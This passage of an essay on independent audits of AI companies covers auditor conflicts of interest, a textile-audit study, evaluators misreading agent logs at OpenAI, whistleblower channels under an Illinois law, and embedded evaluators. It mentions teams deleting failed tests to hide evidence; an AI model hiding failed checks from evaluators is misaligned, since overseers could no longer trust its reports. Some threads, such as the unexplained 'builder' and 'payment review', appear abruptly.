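Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries, and small textile plants are very different from large AI companies. A published report with a named auditor might also discourage false statements. Still, Illinois could reduce the conflict of interest by collecting a fee from developers, assigning auditors itself and paying someone to repeat part of each audit. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Few organisations can currently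 audit advanced AI models, and some of them may already work with the developers.

### What distance costs

Outsiders also make mistakes that an insider would quickly correct. Until their third visit to OpenAI, METR's investigators thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project, when it was the name of an agent that organised much of the work. The investigators also needed OpenAI's staff to explain how the datasets had been put together, and to help them check millions of records they couldn't examine directly.

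The builder may be the only one that can see a fault in the review. Sion and April found the defect in their test software because a builder rejected the failed tests and explained why they had crashed. If they had kept the builder entirely out of the process, they might have blamed the reviewers for hundreds of bad tests.

Insiders can also know which evidence is missing. An engineer can report that the team deleted a failed test, which a sealed packet wouldn't show. The Illinois Act requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report problems internally and to send monthly updates to the person who reported. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, employees may also use a hotline run by the state's attorney general. An auditor would benefit from a similar channel, since an internal report goes first to the company under audit.

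The IEEE standard describes this trade-off in an arrangement it calls "integrated". The verifiers work alongside the developers and give them rapid feedback, while another organisation controls the verifiers' management and budget. The verifiers lose some technical independence in return for earlier and better access.

An outside evaluator embedded in an AI company could work on the same terms. The evaluator would have a desk, access to internal systems and daily contact with the staff, but an outside body would choose the evaluator, pay the salary and decide what to publish. That body should also replace its evaluators regularly, because long contact with the company could bias them. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

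For the payment review, the shop can let the builder's team point out missing logs, explain the specification's history and dispute any counterexample in writing. The reviewer's service should store those objections with the verdict, and someone outside the team should decide which are right.
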